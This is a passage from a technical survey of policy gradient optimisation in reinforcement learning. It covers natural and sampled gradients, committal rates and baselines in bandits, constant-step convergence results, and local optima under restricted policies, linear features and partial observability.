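This gives a polynomial guarantee. With a suitable λ, gradient ascent finds a policy within ε of the optimum in at most 320·|S|²·|A|²·D²/((1−γ)⁶·ε²) steps, where D is the distribution mismatch coefficient. The guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, not the last one. The barrier also reduces accuracy because it forces the policy to keep taking bad actions, so λ has to shrink in proportion to ε.

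### Natural policy gradient

The *natural policy gradient* multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, so that it measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's action probabilities. Under softmax the inverse cancels both d(s) and π(a|s), and the update becomes

θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + η · A(s, a)/(1−γ).

The score of a rare action now rises in proportion to its advantage. Each update multiplies π(a|s) by exp(η·A(s, a)/(1−γ)) and divides the result by Z(s), which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

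The proof of convergence by Agarwal and colleagues is short. Solving the update for the advantage and inserting the result into the performance difference lemma gives, for the policy π_t after t steps,

J* − J(π_t) = (1/η) · E[ KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) + log Z_t(s) ].

E averages over the states that an optimal policy visits, and KL(π*‖π), the relative entropy, measures how far π is from π*. Summed over T steps, the KL terms cancel except for the first and last, which together contribute at most log|A| if training starts from a uniform policy. The log Z terms are bounded by the improvement in return at each step, and these improvements add up to at most the whole range of possible returns. The return never falls from one step to the next, so the final gap is no larger than the average gap:

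J* − J(π_T) ≤ log|A|/(η·T) + 1/((1−γ)²·T).

If η ≥ (1−γ)²·log|A|, the method gets within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1−γ)²·ε) steps, regardless of the number of states, the number of actions and the distribution mismatch coefficient. On the hard chain with γ = 0.99 and rewards rescaled to [0, 1], this guarantees an average gap of at most 0.07 within about 570,000 steps.

The table compares the remedies on the two-armed bandit. It gives the time gradient flow needs to raise the good arm's probability from 0.0001 to 1/2, and that probability's final value.

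| Method | Rate of change of the score difference x | Time to reach 1/2 | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2p(1−p) | 5,009 | 1 |
| Entropy, τ = 0.1 | 2p(1−p)·(1 − 0.1x) | 2,760 | 0.99995 |
| Entropy, τ = 1 | 2p(1−p)·(1 − x) | 555 | 0.73 |
| Log barrier, λ = 0.1 | 2p(1−p) + 0.1·(1−2p) | 65 | 0.95 |
| Natural gradient | 1 | 9.2 | 1 |

Li and colleagues connect the benefit of natural gradients with the practical success of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), two widely used algorithms that build on the same idea. The bound requires the exact advantage of every action, including those the algorithm almost never takes, and natural gradients can behave quite differently with sampled data.

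### Replacing softmax

Inverting the Fisher matrix takes a lot of computation for large models, so some researchers change the map from scores to probabilities instead. In each state, softmax gives the probabilities that maximise the average score minus their relative entropy to a reference policy. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the relative entropy with other measures of difference and adds the same measure, with weight λ, as a penalty on the return. Its main example is the *Tsallis* family, with a parameter α between 0 and 1. As an action's score falls, its probability falls only like a power of the score under Tsallis, rather than exponentially as under softmax.

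Labbi and colleagues prove that, with the penalty, raising any action probability that is below a certain floor up to that floor does not lower the penalised return. Their algorithm does this after every step. For the entropy penalty, the floor is exponentially small in 1/(λ·(1−γ)²·ρ_min), where ρ_min is the smallest probability that a run starts in any given state. For the Tsallis penalty, it is a power of the same quantity.

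To come within ε of the best unpenalised return, λ has to be proportional to ε. The number of samples in the guarantee then grows exponentially with 1/ε and 1/(1−γ) for softmax with entropy, but only polynomially for Tsallis. With the best choice of α, the polynomial is of order ε^(−12), which is a trillion for ε = 0.1.

Both figures are upper bounds, and Li and colleagues warn that comparing such bounds does not prove one algorithm faster than another. Their own lower bound applies to softmax without a penalty. Changing the parameterisation does not by itself shorten the plateau. In the two-armed bandit with α = 1/2, a uniform reference policy and no penalty, a small probability p grows at about 4p³, slower than the 2p² of softmax. The better guarantee comes from combining the parameterisation with the matching penalty.

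Labbi and colleagues also tested PPO with Tsallis policies. On a pole-balancing task, the versions with α below 1 beat standard PPO, and their margin grew as the rewards became noisier. On the largest versions of DeepSea, a grid in which only one path leads to the reward, α = 0.7 did best.

### Removing the pull of worse arms

Mei and Osband keep softmax and the original objective but change the update. Their *delightful policy gradient* multiplies each action's term in the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the product of the action's advantage and its surprisal, −log π(a|s). In the limiting case, the update drops all actions with negative advantage. Otherwise, a bad action's weight falls towards zero as the action becomes rarer. In the three-armed bandit, this removes the worst arm's contribution. That arm gives the second-best arm its positive advantage by lowering the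 average reward.

Mei and Osband prove that the limiting version escapes from the neighbourhood of a suboptimal arm j within

4K/(Δ·ε₀) · log(π₀(j)/π₀(a*))

time units, where K is the number of arms, Δ is the difference in reward between the best arm and arm j, π₀ is the initial policy and ε₀ is the initial probability of all arms other than j. The result requires the best arm to hold at least a share 1/K of ε₀.

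They describe this time as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio, but it is also inversely proportional to ε₀. In the two-armed bandit, ε₀ is the good arm's own probability, and no arm is worse than the favourite. The modified update takes about 5,015 time units to get from 0.0001 to 1/2, slightly longer than the plain gradient. The modified update removes the self-trapping effect but keeps the factor π(a).

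The method does help when worse arms are present. Mei and Osband simulated rewards of 1, 1−Δ and 0, starting with nearly all the probability on the second arm, and reduced Δ from 0.5 to 0.01. The escape time grew faster than 1/Δ for the plain gradient and roughly in proportion to 1/Δ for the modified update. They also trained a small neural network to give the same wrong answer for every image of a handwritten digit, then trained it on rewards for correct answers. The longer the first phase lasted, the worse the plain gradient did after 10,000 steps of the second, but the error of the modified update stayed about the same. All wrong answers earn the same reward in this task, so worse arms cannot explain the plain gradient's poor performance.

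The guarantees apply only when each state has its own scores. Mei and Osband give an example with two equally likely states and a single parameter, the probability p of taking a certain action in either state. The action earns 10 in one state and −100 in the other, and the alternative earns 0 in both. The return is therefore −45p, and the plain gradient drives p to 0. The limiting version of the modified update ignores the large negative advantage in the second state and settles at p = 1/11, where the return is about −4.1.

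## Exact gradients and sampled gradients

The gradient formulas in the earlier sections average over every action and transition, so a learner can compute the gradient exactly only if it has the transition probabilities and rewards. In practice it estimates the gradient from runs of its current policy. Sampling leaves the landscape unchanged but adds error to each step. The size of that error depends on the policy, because the policy determines which actions the learner tries.

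### The score-function estimate

In a bandit, the REINFORCE, or *score-function*, estimate of the gradient is R·∇log π(a), where a is the arm the learner draws and R is the reward it receives. (The score in this name is ∇log π, which is different from the softmax scores θ.) Under softmax, a step of size η adds η·R·(1 − π(a)) to the score of the drawn arm and subtracts η·R·π(b) from the score of every other arm b. On average, the score of arm b changes by η·π(b)·(r(b) − J), where r(b) is the arm's mean reward. This is the exact gradient step, so the estimate is unbiased.

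Suppose a policy chooses between two arms with fixed rewards of 1 and 1/2, and picks the better one with probability p. The sampled gradient with respect to the better arm's score is 1−p with probability p and −p/2 otherwise. Its mean is p(1−p)/2 and its standard deviation is (1 − p/2)·√(p(1−p)).

At p = 1/2 the standard deviation of the sampled gradient is 3 times its mean, so averaging 9 samples brings the standard deviation down to the size of the mean. This takes 400 samples at p = 0.01 and 40,000 at p = 0.0001. As the better arm becomes rare, the standard deviation shrinks like √p but the mean shrinks like p, so on a plateau the sampled gradient is mostly noise.

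### Fast updates commit too early

The natural policy gradient cancels the factor π(a) that makes softmax slow. In the bandit above, 20 exact steps of size 1 from a uniform policy bring the return within about 0.00002 of the best, compared with about 0.03 for the plain gradient. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) asked whether this advantage holds when the gradient is sampled. They studied bandits with fixed rewards between 0 and 1, so the draw of the arm is the only source of randomness.

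With exact gradients, the natural gradient method and a method that divides the gradient by its length both converge geometrically. With one sampled arm per step, each has a positive probability of converging to a suboptimal arm. The plain softmax gradient method is the slowest of the three with exact gradients, but it still converges to the optimum with sampled ones.

With a sampled natural gradient, the learner adds η·r(a)/π(a) to the score of the drawn arm and leaves the other scores unchanged. Dividing by π(a) compensates for how rarely the learner draws some arms, so this estimate is unbiased too. But its mean square, the sum of r(a)²/π(a) over the arms, grows without limit as any arm's probability approaches zero.

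Suppose the learner starts with equal probabilities and η = 1, and happens to draw the worse arm first. That arm's score rises by 0.5/0.5 = 1, and its probability from 0.5 to 0.731. A second draw adds 0.5/0.731 = 0.684 and takes it to 0.843, a third takes it to 0.907, and every further draw adds at least 0.5. The probability that the learner never draws the better arm at all is

0.5 × 0.731 × 0.843 × 0.907 × 0.944 × … ≈ 0.24.

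The factors approach 1 so quickly that the infinite product stays positive. About one run in four therefore locks in the worse arm without ever trying the better one, and other runs can lock it in after trying both.

With the plain gradient, each draw in the same unlucky run raises the worse arm's lead over the better one by only 1−q, where q is the worse arm's current probability. The lead therefore grows like log n, and the better arm still has a probability of about 1/n after n draws.

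| All of the first n draws are the worse arm | Plain softmax gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| n = 10 | 6.6% | 24.4% |
| n = 100 | 0.62% | 24.2% |
| n = 1,000 | 0.06% | 24.2% |

An unbiased estimate can fail this often because rare, very large corrections balance many small errors. After ten draws of the worse arm, the better arm has a probability of 0.27%. If the learner drew the better arm, the update would add 365 to that arm's score, and the learner would in effect always draw that arm afterwards. Most runs that reach this point never receive that correction.

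Mei, Dai and colleagues measure this tendency with the *committal rate*. The committal rate of arm a is the largest α for which 1 − π(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α when the learner draws a at every step. It is 1 for the plain softmax gradient and infinite for the natural gradient. They prove that an algorithm can reach the optimum with probability 1 only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every suboptimal arm. The threshold is 1 because the probabilities of drawing another arm must sum to infinity over time, as 1/t does and e^(−t/2) does not. The condition is not sufficient, because an algorithm that never changes its policy has a committal rate of 0 and learns nothing.

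To converge quickly, an algorithm must commit quickly to the best arm, but until it can distinguish the arms it will commit just as quickly to another. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove a trade-off for methods with equal committal rates for the best arm and at least one other, provided that drawing only the best arm is also the quickest way to raise its probability. Such a method cannot both reach the optimum with probability 1 and have a positive probability of converging to a single arm faster than 1/t. They suggest that this is why popular algorithms based on the natural gradient, such as TRPO and PPO, are so sensitive to the random seed. Their proposed remedy is to run several independent copies and keep the best one, since the probability that all of them fail falls geometrically with the number of copies.

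### What a baseline changes

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward can prevent the failure. If b lies between 1/2 and 1 in the example, drawing the worse arm lowers its probability and drawing the better arm raises it. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that the sampled natural gradient then converges geometrically to the optimum with probability 1. This requires the learner to know a number between the best and second-best rewards.

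Baselines help here for a reason other than variance reduction, which is the usual argument for them. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compares baselines 1/2 above and 1/2 below the minimum-variance choice. Their gradient estimates have the same variance, but their learning curves differ qualitatively. The paper also shows that the natural gradient can converge to a suboptimal policy with the minimum-variance baseline, while some larger baselines guarantee convergence to an optimal one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the value of the current policy also works as a baseline, and attributes this to less committal updates. With two arms, this happens because the value always lies between the two rewards.

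A learner has to estimate this value. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, found that adding the average of past rewards as a baseline to the plain gradient slowed learning in a ten-armed bandit where the best arm started with a probability of 0.03 or 0.02. The learner had mostly drawn one suboptimal arm, so the baseline was close to that arm's reward. Drawing the best arm then raised that arm's score by less than it would have without a baseline.

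### Convergence of the plain gradient with a constant step

Textbook stochastic optimisation uses step sizes that shrink over time. A step of size η gains about η·‖∇J‖² and loses up to η²/2 times the curvature times the mean square of the gradient estimate. If the curvature and the mean square stay constant while the gradient tends to zero, the possible loss eventually exceeds the gain for any fixed η.

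Mei, Zhong and colleagues prove that this does not happen in a softmax bandit. The curvature and the mean square of the estimate are each at most a constant times ‖∇J‖. In the two-armed example, the mean square and the gradient norm are both proportional to p when p is small. Gain and loss therefore shrink together, and a small enough constant step always makes progress on average. With such a step, the probability of the best arm tends to 1 *almost surely*, meaning in all runs except a set of probability zero.

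*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to every constant learning rate. The proof first shows that no run ends up drawing a single arm forever. If one did, the probabilities of the other arms would have a finite sum over time. Since the updates are proportional to those probabilities, all scores would stay bounded. Bounded scores would keep every arm's probability above some fixed positive number, so the learner would draw the other arms infinitely often, contradicting the assumption. A second argument by contradiction shows that the learner draws the best arm infinitely often.

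Almost-sure convergence does not bound how long convergence takes. The same paper reports simulations with four arms whose mean rewards are 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. The 2023 theorem allows a step size of about 0.00007 for this problem. With step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. After a million iterations, one run in ten was still far from the optimum with a step size of 100, and three in ten were with a step size of 1,000. Among the runs that converged, those with larger step sizes ended much closer to the optimum.

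These stuck runs increase *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always drawing the best arm. In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) find a sharp threshold for two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ. If η is slightly below Δ, expected regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps T. If η is above roughly Δ, expected regret on some problems grows at least about as fast as T^(1−Δ/η). In their simulation with Δ = 0.1, the share of runs that did worse over 20,000 steps than drawing arms at random was 0.06% for η = Δ/2, 0.5% for η = Δ, 3.6% for η = 2Δ and 15.5% for η = 5Δ. Choosing η therefore requires some idea of Δ, which the learner is trying to find out. They also show that with K arms, η has to shrink at least as fast as 1/K.

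Having many arms makes matters worse. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, replaces the algorithm with a continuous-time approximation and considers one arm with reward 1, one with reward 1−Δ and many with reward 0. While the bad arms lose probability, the scores of both good arms rise, and which rises faster depends on noise. By the time the bad arms have almost disappeared, one good arm holds nearly all the probability, and it may be the one with reward 1−Δ. This is the self-trapping that Mei and Osband describe for exact gradients, except that here it can happen from a uniform start. Unless η is of order Δ², regret grows linearly with the length of the run, even if the number of arms is only logarithmic in that length. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for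 the discrete algorithm.

Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, obtain logarithmic regret in continuous time for η up to order Δ/K. This does not contradict Lattimore's example, because their bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the number of arms, and with as many arms as that example has, the term exceeds the length of the run.

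The table sets out the conditions. "Gap" means the difference in mean reward from the best arm.

| Source | Rewards | Constant learning rate η | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei, Zhong and colleagues | Between −R and R, no two means equal | δ²/(40·K^1.5·R³), with δ the smallest difference between any two means | Almost sure convergence; expected gap of order 1/t |
| *Small steps no more* | Bounded, no two means equal | Any | Almost sure convergence; after some random time, average gap of order log T/T |
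| Baudry and colleagues | Two arms, between −1 and 1 | Slightly below the gap | Expected regret of order log T/η |
| Lattimore, discrete time | Between 0 and 1, ties allowed | (smallest gap)²/(120 · largest gap · log(TK)) | Expected regret of order K·log K·log T/η |
| Jia and Ouyang, continuous time | Gaussian noise, one best arm | Any | Almost sure convergence |
| Jia and Ouyang, continuous time | Gaussian noise, one best arm | Below 2·gap/(K·variance), for every other arm | Expected regret of order log T |

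The 1/t rate in the first row is in some doubt. Baudry and colleagues found a possible gap in its proof and repaired it for two arms. Lattimore expects a corrected proof for more arms would probably give a power of log T in the regret instead of log T itself. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) proves convergence at any constant learning rate when the rewards of all arms share a bounded, changing offset, and requires only that the best arm be unique.

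### Why the number of samples stays at order 1/ε²

These results are for a single decision, where the main difficulty is a vanishing gradient. Suppose instead that the landscape is as good as one could ask, with gradient domination everywhere. With exact gradients, no data are needed. Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, prove that sampling still has a price. They assume

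J* − J(θ) ≤ χ · ‖G(θ)‖ + ψ,

where G(θ) is the gradient or, if there are constraints, its projected counterpart. They call this *weak gradient domination*. The word "weak" refers here to the allowance ψ, not to the power of the gradient. With ψ = 0 the condition is ordinary first-power gradient domination. With ψ > 0 there may be suboptimal local maxima, as long as their return is within ψ of the best.

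Their lower bound holds even for ψ = 0. For every discount factor of at least 2/3 and every small enough ε, there are problems satisfying the assumptions in which any algorithm that comes within ε of the best return on average needs at least on the order of

R²/((1−γ)²·ε²)

runs, where R is the largest reward. For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 1, a hundredth of the largest possible return, this is 10,000 runs before constants.

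Random transitions make it hard to tell from samples which action is better. Suppose one action leads to a rewarding state with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51. The success rate observed over n tries has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, so it takes 2,500 tries of an action to bring the error down to 0.01, the difference between the two probabilities. Halving that difference quadruples the number of tries. The exact gradient points towards the better action everywhere, but which action is better depends on the transition probabilities, and the learner has to estimate those from data.

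Some earlier methods reached the 1/ε² rate, but with second-order or similar information. Methods that used only gradients needed between 1/ε^2.5 and 1/ε³ runs. No general algorithm that receives only noisy gradients can do better than 1/ε³. In reinforcement learning, however, a recorded run contains the states, actions and rewards, so an algorithm can reweight it to estimate the gradient of a different policy. Cesani and colleagues use this to correct a running gradient estimate instead of building a new one at each step. The weights can become huge when the two policies differ, so the method mixes in runs of the policy whose gradient it is estimating, a technique called *defensive importance sampling*. The method needs about 1/ε² runs, up to logarithmic factors, and the guarantee holds for the last policy it produces.

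The usefulness of this result for softmax policies depends on χ. In the two-armed bandit with rewards 1 and 0, if the scores are unrestricted, the plateau near p = 0 means that the assumption holds only when ψ is at least 1. That is the whole range of returns, so the assumption is then uninformative. If both scores are constrained to lie between −5 and 5, the assumption holds with ψ = 0, but χ has to be about 15,600. The constant in the new method's bound on the number of runs depends on χ, so a plateau makes that bound very large.

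If a landscape has no suboptimal stationary points, following sufficiently accurate gradient estimates therefore leads to a good policy, and under gradient domination with a moderate constant, a polynomial number of samples is enough. Neither property guarantees that a learner will keep collecting the samples it needs. In the two-armed example, the plain and natural gradients optimise the same objective, but only one of the two methods keeps sampling the better arm. In the long chain of Agarwal and colleagues, every sampled gradient is exactly zero when no run reaches the reward.

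## Restricted policies and hidden state: where real local optima appear

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the agent can choose its action probabilities separately in every state. A policy with fewer parameters than states cannot do this, and neither can an agent whose sensors cannot tell some states apart. A change that helps in one state can therefore do harm in another. Gradient ascent may then stop at a local maximum that is not global, even with exact gradients and episodes that start in every state.

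### The trap in the two-state problem

Suppose the agent in the two-state problem of Bhandari and Russo has to go right with the same probability θ in both states. These policies form a straight line from "always left" (θ = 0) to "always right" (θ = 1), and their cost is 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ². The optimal policy is in this class, at θ = 1, but the cost rises as θ increases from 0. "Always left" is therefore a strict local maximum of the return, and gradient ascent from any θ below 0.325 ends there.

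The superlevel sets are also disconnected. The policies with a cost of at most 6 are those with θ between 0 and 0.09 or between 0.56 and 1. The class is one-dimensional, so every path between these two intervals passes through the worse policies that separate them. The same happens at every cost level from 5.4 up to the peak of about 6.67.

If each state has its own probability, the local optimum disappears, because the agent can safely change its behaviour in the right state first and then in the left. The one-parameter class does not contain the intermediate policy, which stays put in both states at a cost of 3.0.

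In the chain of two decisions, starting some runs in the second state removed the bad stationary point. That remedy fails here. Let p be the share of runs that start on the left. Under "always left" the agent spends p + 4 discounted steps in the left state, where going right once costs 1.8 more, and 1 − p in the right state, where it saves 1.2. The cost at θ = 0 therefore rises at the rate

1.8·(p + 4) − 1.2·(1 − p) = 6 + 3p,

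which is positive for every p.

### Closure under policy improvement

Bhandari and Russo explain which restricted classes avoid such traps by comparing gradient ascent with policy iteration. The *one-step problem* is to choose a policy π′ that maximises the average return when the agent follows π′ for one step and then goes back to its current policy π. The average is over states, weighted by the time π spends in each. Policy iteration solves this problem over all policies, whereas a learner with a restricted class can only solve it within that class.

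A policy class is *closed under policy improvement* if, for each of its policies π, it also contains a policy that takes, in every state, the best action given that π is followed afterwards. Bhandari and Russo prove that every stationary point of the return is globally optimal if the class has this property, the one-step problem has no suboptimal stationary points, the return is differentiable, and training runs can start in the states an optimal policy visits.

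The proof takes three steps.

1. By the policy gradient theorem, the gradient of the return at π equals the gradient of the one-step problem at π′ = π. If π is stationary for the return, it is therefore stationary for the one-step problem, and so it solves that problem within the class.
2. By closure, the best solution within the class is as good as the best among all policies. No policy whatever improves on π in a single step, at least in the states that π visits.
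3. Since training runs cover the states an optimal policy visits, π satisfies Bellman's optimality equation there, and this makes it optimal.

The two-state trap violates only the closure condition. If the current policy goes right with probability θ, then going right from the left state has a cost 1.8 − 2.4θ higher than staying, and staying in the right state has a cost 1.2 + 2.4θ lower than leaving. For θ below 0.75, the improved policy therefore stays put in both states, but no policy in the class can do this because each uses the same probability of going right in both states. The cost in the one-step problem is linear in the new probability, with slope 7.8 − 24θ. At θ = 0 this slope is positive, so the best probability within the class is still 0. Step 1 of the proof therefore holds, but step 2 fails.

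The policy class contains the optimal policy, "always right", but this does not help at θ = 0. The one-step problem assumes that the agent returns to its old behaviour after one step, and going right is good only if the agent keeps going right. Closure is a stronger requirement than containing an optimal policy, though much weaker than containing every policy.

Even a policy class with one parameter can be free of suboptimal local optima. In optimal stopping, the policies that accept every offer above a threshold form such a class. If offers are uniform between 1 and 2 and each round of waiting multiplies the reward by 0.9, an agent that accepts everything earns 1.5 on average. Waiting is then worth 0.9 · 1.5 = 1.35, so the improved policy accepts offers above 1.35. A second round of improvement raises the threshold to 1.430 and a third to 1.435, which is nearly optimal. Each round produces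 another threshold policy, so the class is closed under policy improvement and has no suboptimal local optima.

In the theorem's quantitative form, if the one-step problem satisfies a gradient domination bound, the return satisfies one too, with a constant larger by a factor of at most D/(1−γ), where D is the distribution mismatch coefficient.

For problems that last a fixed number of steps, Bhandari and Russo show that if the policy has separate parameters for each step, every stationary point is optimal as long as the policy class contains an optimal policy. Training runs must also be able to start at every step, and the one-step problem must be well behaved when the agent acts optimally afterwards. The proof starts from the last step, whose parameters affect nothing later and so must be optimal at a stationary point. The agent therefore acts optimally after the second-to-last step, so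 the parameters for that step must be optimal too, and the argument repeats back to the first step. The theorem covers a shop that restocks to a target level chosen separately for each period. It does not cover the two-state agent, because with a fixed end the best last move is to stay put in either state, and a policy with a single probability per step cannot do that.

Few rich policy classes are exactly closed. Bhandari and Russo therefore let ε be the largest amount by which the best one-step policy in the class falls short of the best one-step policy overall, for any current policy in the class. Every stationary point is then within

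D · ε / (1−γ)²

of the optimal return. The bound is useful if ε is tiny, as one might hope for a large neural network or for a scheme that groups only very similar states. For the two-state agent it is useless. The worst case is θ = 0.325, where ε is 0.67, and with D = 2.2 the bound is 37, although no two policies differ in cost by more than 8.8. The proof needs the shortfall only at the stationary point itself. At "always left" that is 0.08 · 1.2 = 0.096, which gives 5.28, the same bound as the gradient domination lemma.

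### Plans that need several changes

DeWeese and Qu explain why gradient methods get stuck at "always left". Raising θ from 0 to a small number δ gives a run in which the agent goes right m times a probability of order δ^m. The derivative divides the change in cost by δ and lets δ shrink to zero, so runs with two or more moves to the right contribute nothing. The derivative therefore depends only on the effect of going right once and then left forever. From the left state, this costs 2 + 0.8 · 2 = 3.6 over two steps, compared with 1.8 for staying. The agent would have to stay on the right for several steps to make up the extra cost of crossing, but such runs don't affect the gradient.

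In the full policy class, the agent can learn a multi-step plan one step at a time, starting from the last, if training runs reach the later states. In the restricted class, the choice at one step constrains the choices at others, so the agent may not be able to learn them separately.

DeWeese and Qu's remedy changes how often the agent randomises during training. Any stochastic policy in the class can be treated as a probability distribution over deterministic policies. In the two-state problem, this distribution picks "always right" with probability θ and "always left" otherwise. The agent ordinarily samples a deterministic policy at every step, but in the *k-step* version it follows each sampled policy for k steps. The gradient formula has the same form, but the Q-function now gives the cost of following a sampled policy for k steps and then returning to the stochastic policy.

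The second and third columns show what the agent loses or gains by going right for k steps before returning to "always left". The last column shows how fast the cost changes as θ rises from 0.

| k | Extra cost from the left state | Saving from the right state | Slope of the cost at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 7.80 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 2.16 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 2.93 | −1.05 |
| 4 | −0.54 | 3.54 | −2.12 |

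At k = 3 the slope turns negative and "always left" stops being a local optimum, which agrees with DeWeese and Qu's simulation. As k grows, the cost approaches the straight line 5.4 − 4.2θ. In this limit the agent draws only once, so it is the agent with the single coin toss, whose occupancy measures mix linearly. Increasing k therefore moves the objective from the curved landscape of the restricted class towards the linear one.

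The guarantee applies to any set of deterministic policies, provided the learner may use every lottery over them. At every stationary point of the k-step objective, a policy drawn from the lottery costs on average at most

8 · γ^k · g/(1−γ)

more than the best deterministic policy in the set, where g is the largest cost of a single step. Projected gradient descent approaches this level at a rate of 1/T. In the two-state problem the bound is 80 · 0.8^k. It rules out the trap only from k = 14, whereas the trap is already gone at k = 3. With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1, k must reach about 670 before the bound falls below 1.

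The distribution mismatch coefficient does not appear in the bound, so the method also handles some cases of poor exploration. In the chain of two decisions, an agent that draws one policy and keeps it for both steps sometimes tries "right, right". The agent's return is the probability of drawing that policy, which is linear and has no bad stationary point.

Longer commitment takes more computation. The learner must estimate the k-step value of each drawn policy from the states where it draws. This takes one run of k steps in a deterministic environment and many runs in a random one. At very large k the method amounts to evaluating every policy separately. The lottery may also be enormous, since 100 observations and two actions allow 2^100 deterministic policies. DeWeese and Qu suggest diffusion models for representing such lotteries, but their simulations cover only small examples.

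### Softmax policies with shared features

Log-linear policies, whose softmax scores are weighted sums of features, lie in flexibility between a single probability shared by all states and a free choice in each state. Theorists usually measure how restrictive the features are by the *approximation error*, the distance between the true rewards and the closest weighted sum of the features. Earlier bounds for natural policy gradients add this error to the optimisation error, which suggests that designers should aim for a small approximation error.

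*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows that this measure predicts very little for the plain gradient, even in a bandit with known rewards. In the paper's four examples, each arm has two features and the policy has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂.

| Example | Rewards | Features of the arms, in the same order | Approximation error | Optimal from every start? |
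|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 14.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (2, 0) | 14.3 | No |
| 3 | 12, 8, 3 | (8, 0), (4, 2), (2, 0) | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 12, 8, 4 | (8, 0), (2, 5), (2, 1) | 0 | No |

In the first two examples the features explain almost none of the reward, since the reward vector itself has length 15.2. Yet gradient ascent always finds the best arm in Example 1. Example 2 differs only in that the second and third arms have swapped features.

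Drawing the features as arrows shows the difference. When the parameters are large, the policy nearly always picks the arm whose arrow reaches furthest in the direction of (θ₁, θ₂). In Example 1 the arrows for the rewards 6, 7, 8 and 9 point right, up, left and down, so a learner can turn (θ₁, θ₂) from each arm towards a better neighbour until it reaches the best arm. In Example 2 the rewards in the same order are 6, 8, 7 and 9, so the arm worth 8 has a worse arm on each side and the best arm opposite it.

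This splits the superlevel sets of Example 2. Any path from the second arm's region to the best arm's crosses the line θ₂ = 0, where both arms have a score of zero and are equally likely. The highest return on this line is about 7.66, so for any level between this value and 8, no path within the superlevel set connects the policies near the second arm to those near the best arm.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the rewards. In Example 1, the weights (−1, −1) give the arms scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which rank them correctly. In Example 2, no weights rank the arms correctly. Ranking the first arm above the second requires θ₂ < 0, and ranking the third above the fourth requires θ₁ < 0. The third arm then has a positive score and the second a negative one, so the third is wrongly ranked above the second.

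Preserving the order is still not sufficient. Example 4 has zero approximation error, so some weights reproduce the rewards exactly, but the learner can still get stuck on the second arm. Suppose it starts from (0, 3), where the three arms have scores of 0, 15 and 3. It almost always draws the second arm, and otherwise mostly the third, so it improves by raising θ₂. This raises the scores of the second and third arms, which both have a positive second feature, but not the best arm's score. With small steps, the third arm's probability falls roughly like 1/t and the best arm's like t^(−1.25). The best arm's total effect on the parameters over the rest of the run is therefore finite, and the return settles at 8 instead of 12.

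The additional condition of Lin and colleagues excludes this. Write φ_i for the features of arm i and φ_* for those of the best arm. For any arm i and any two arms j and k that are worse than i (j and k may be the same arm), they require

(φ_i − φ_j) · (φ_* − φ_k) ≥ 0,

with strict inequality if i is the best arm or j = k. Shifting preference from j to i moves the parameters along φ_i − φ_j, and the condition says that such a move must not lower the best arm's score relative to k's. In Example 4, with i the second arm and j = k the third, the product is (0, 4) · (6, −1) = −4. The same product in Example 3 is 12.

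When the features satisfy both conditions, gradient ascent with a small enough constant step converges to the best arm from every starting point. With sampled rewards, the expected gap shrinks at a rate of 1/T for a suitable constant step, and gradient ascent converges almost surely with any constant step. Ordinary softmax with one score per arm satisfies both conditions, so these results extend the bandit theorems for the plain gradient. The results apply only to single decisions, and a designer cannot check the conditions without knowing how the arms rank by reward.

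### Agents that do not see the state

The two-state agent with one probability can also be seen as an agent that cannot tell which state it is in, and so has to act the same way in both. Such agents are modelled with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which the agent receives an observation that depends on the state, possibly with noise. A *memoryless* policy chooses the action from the current observation alone. Such a policy is restricted whatever its parameterisation, because states that give the same observation have to share their action probabilities.

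Müller and Montúfar describe what this restriction does to the occupancy measures. The return remains a linear function of the occupancy measure η, with or without full observation. But the agent can no longer reach the whole polytope. For the two-state agent the restriction is

η(left, go right)/d(left) = η(right, go right)/d(right),

where the first entry of η is the state. This is linear in the action probabilities, but after one multiplies out the denominators it becomes quadratic in η:

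η(left, go left) · η(right, go right) = η(left, go right) · η(right, go left).

The even mixture of "always left" and "always right" badly violates the equation, since one side is 0.46 · 0.44 ≈ 0.20 and the other is 0.06 · 0.04 = 0.0024. The path that proves connectedness in the full class therefore runs outside the set of policies available to this agent. In the quadrilateral of occupancy measures, the available policies form a curve that joins the corners "always left" and "always right". The curve bends towards the corner where the agent switches sides at every step, which is the policy with the highest cost. Because the cost is linear on the quadrilateral, the local optimum comes from this bend.

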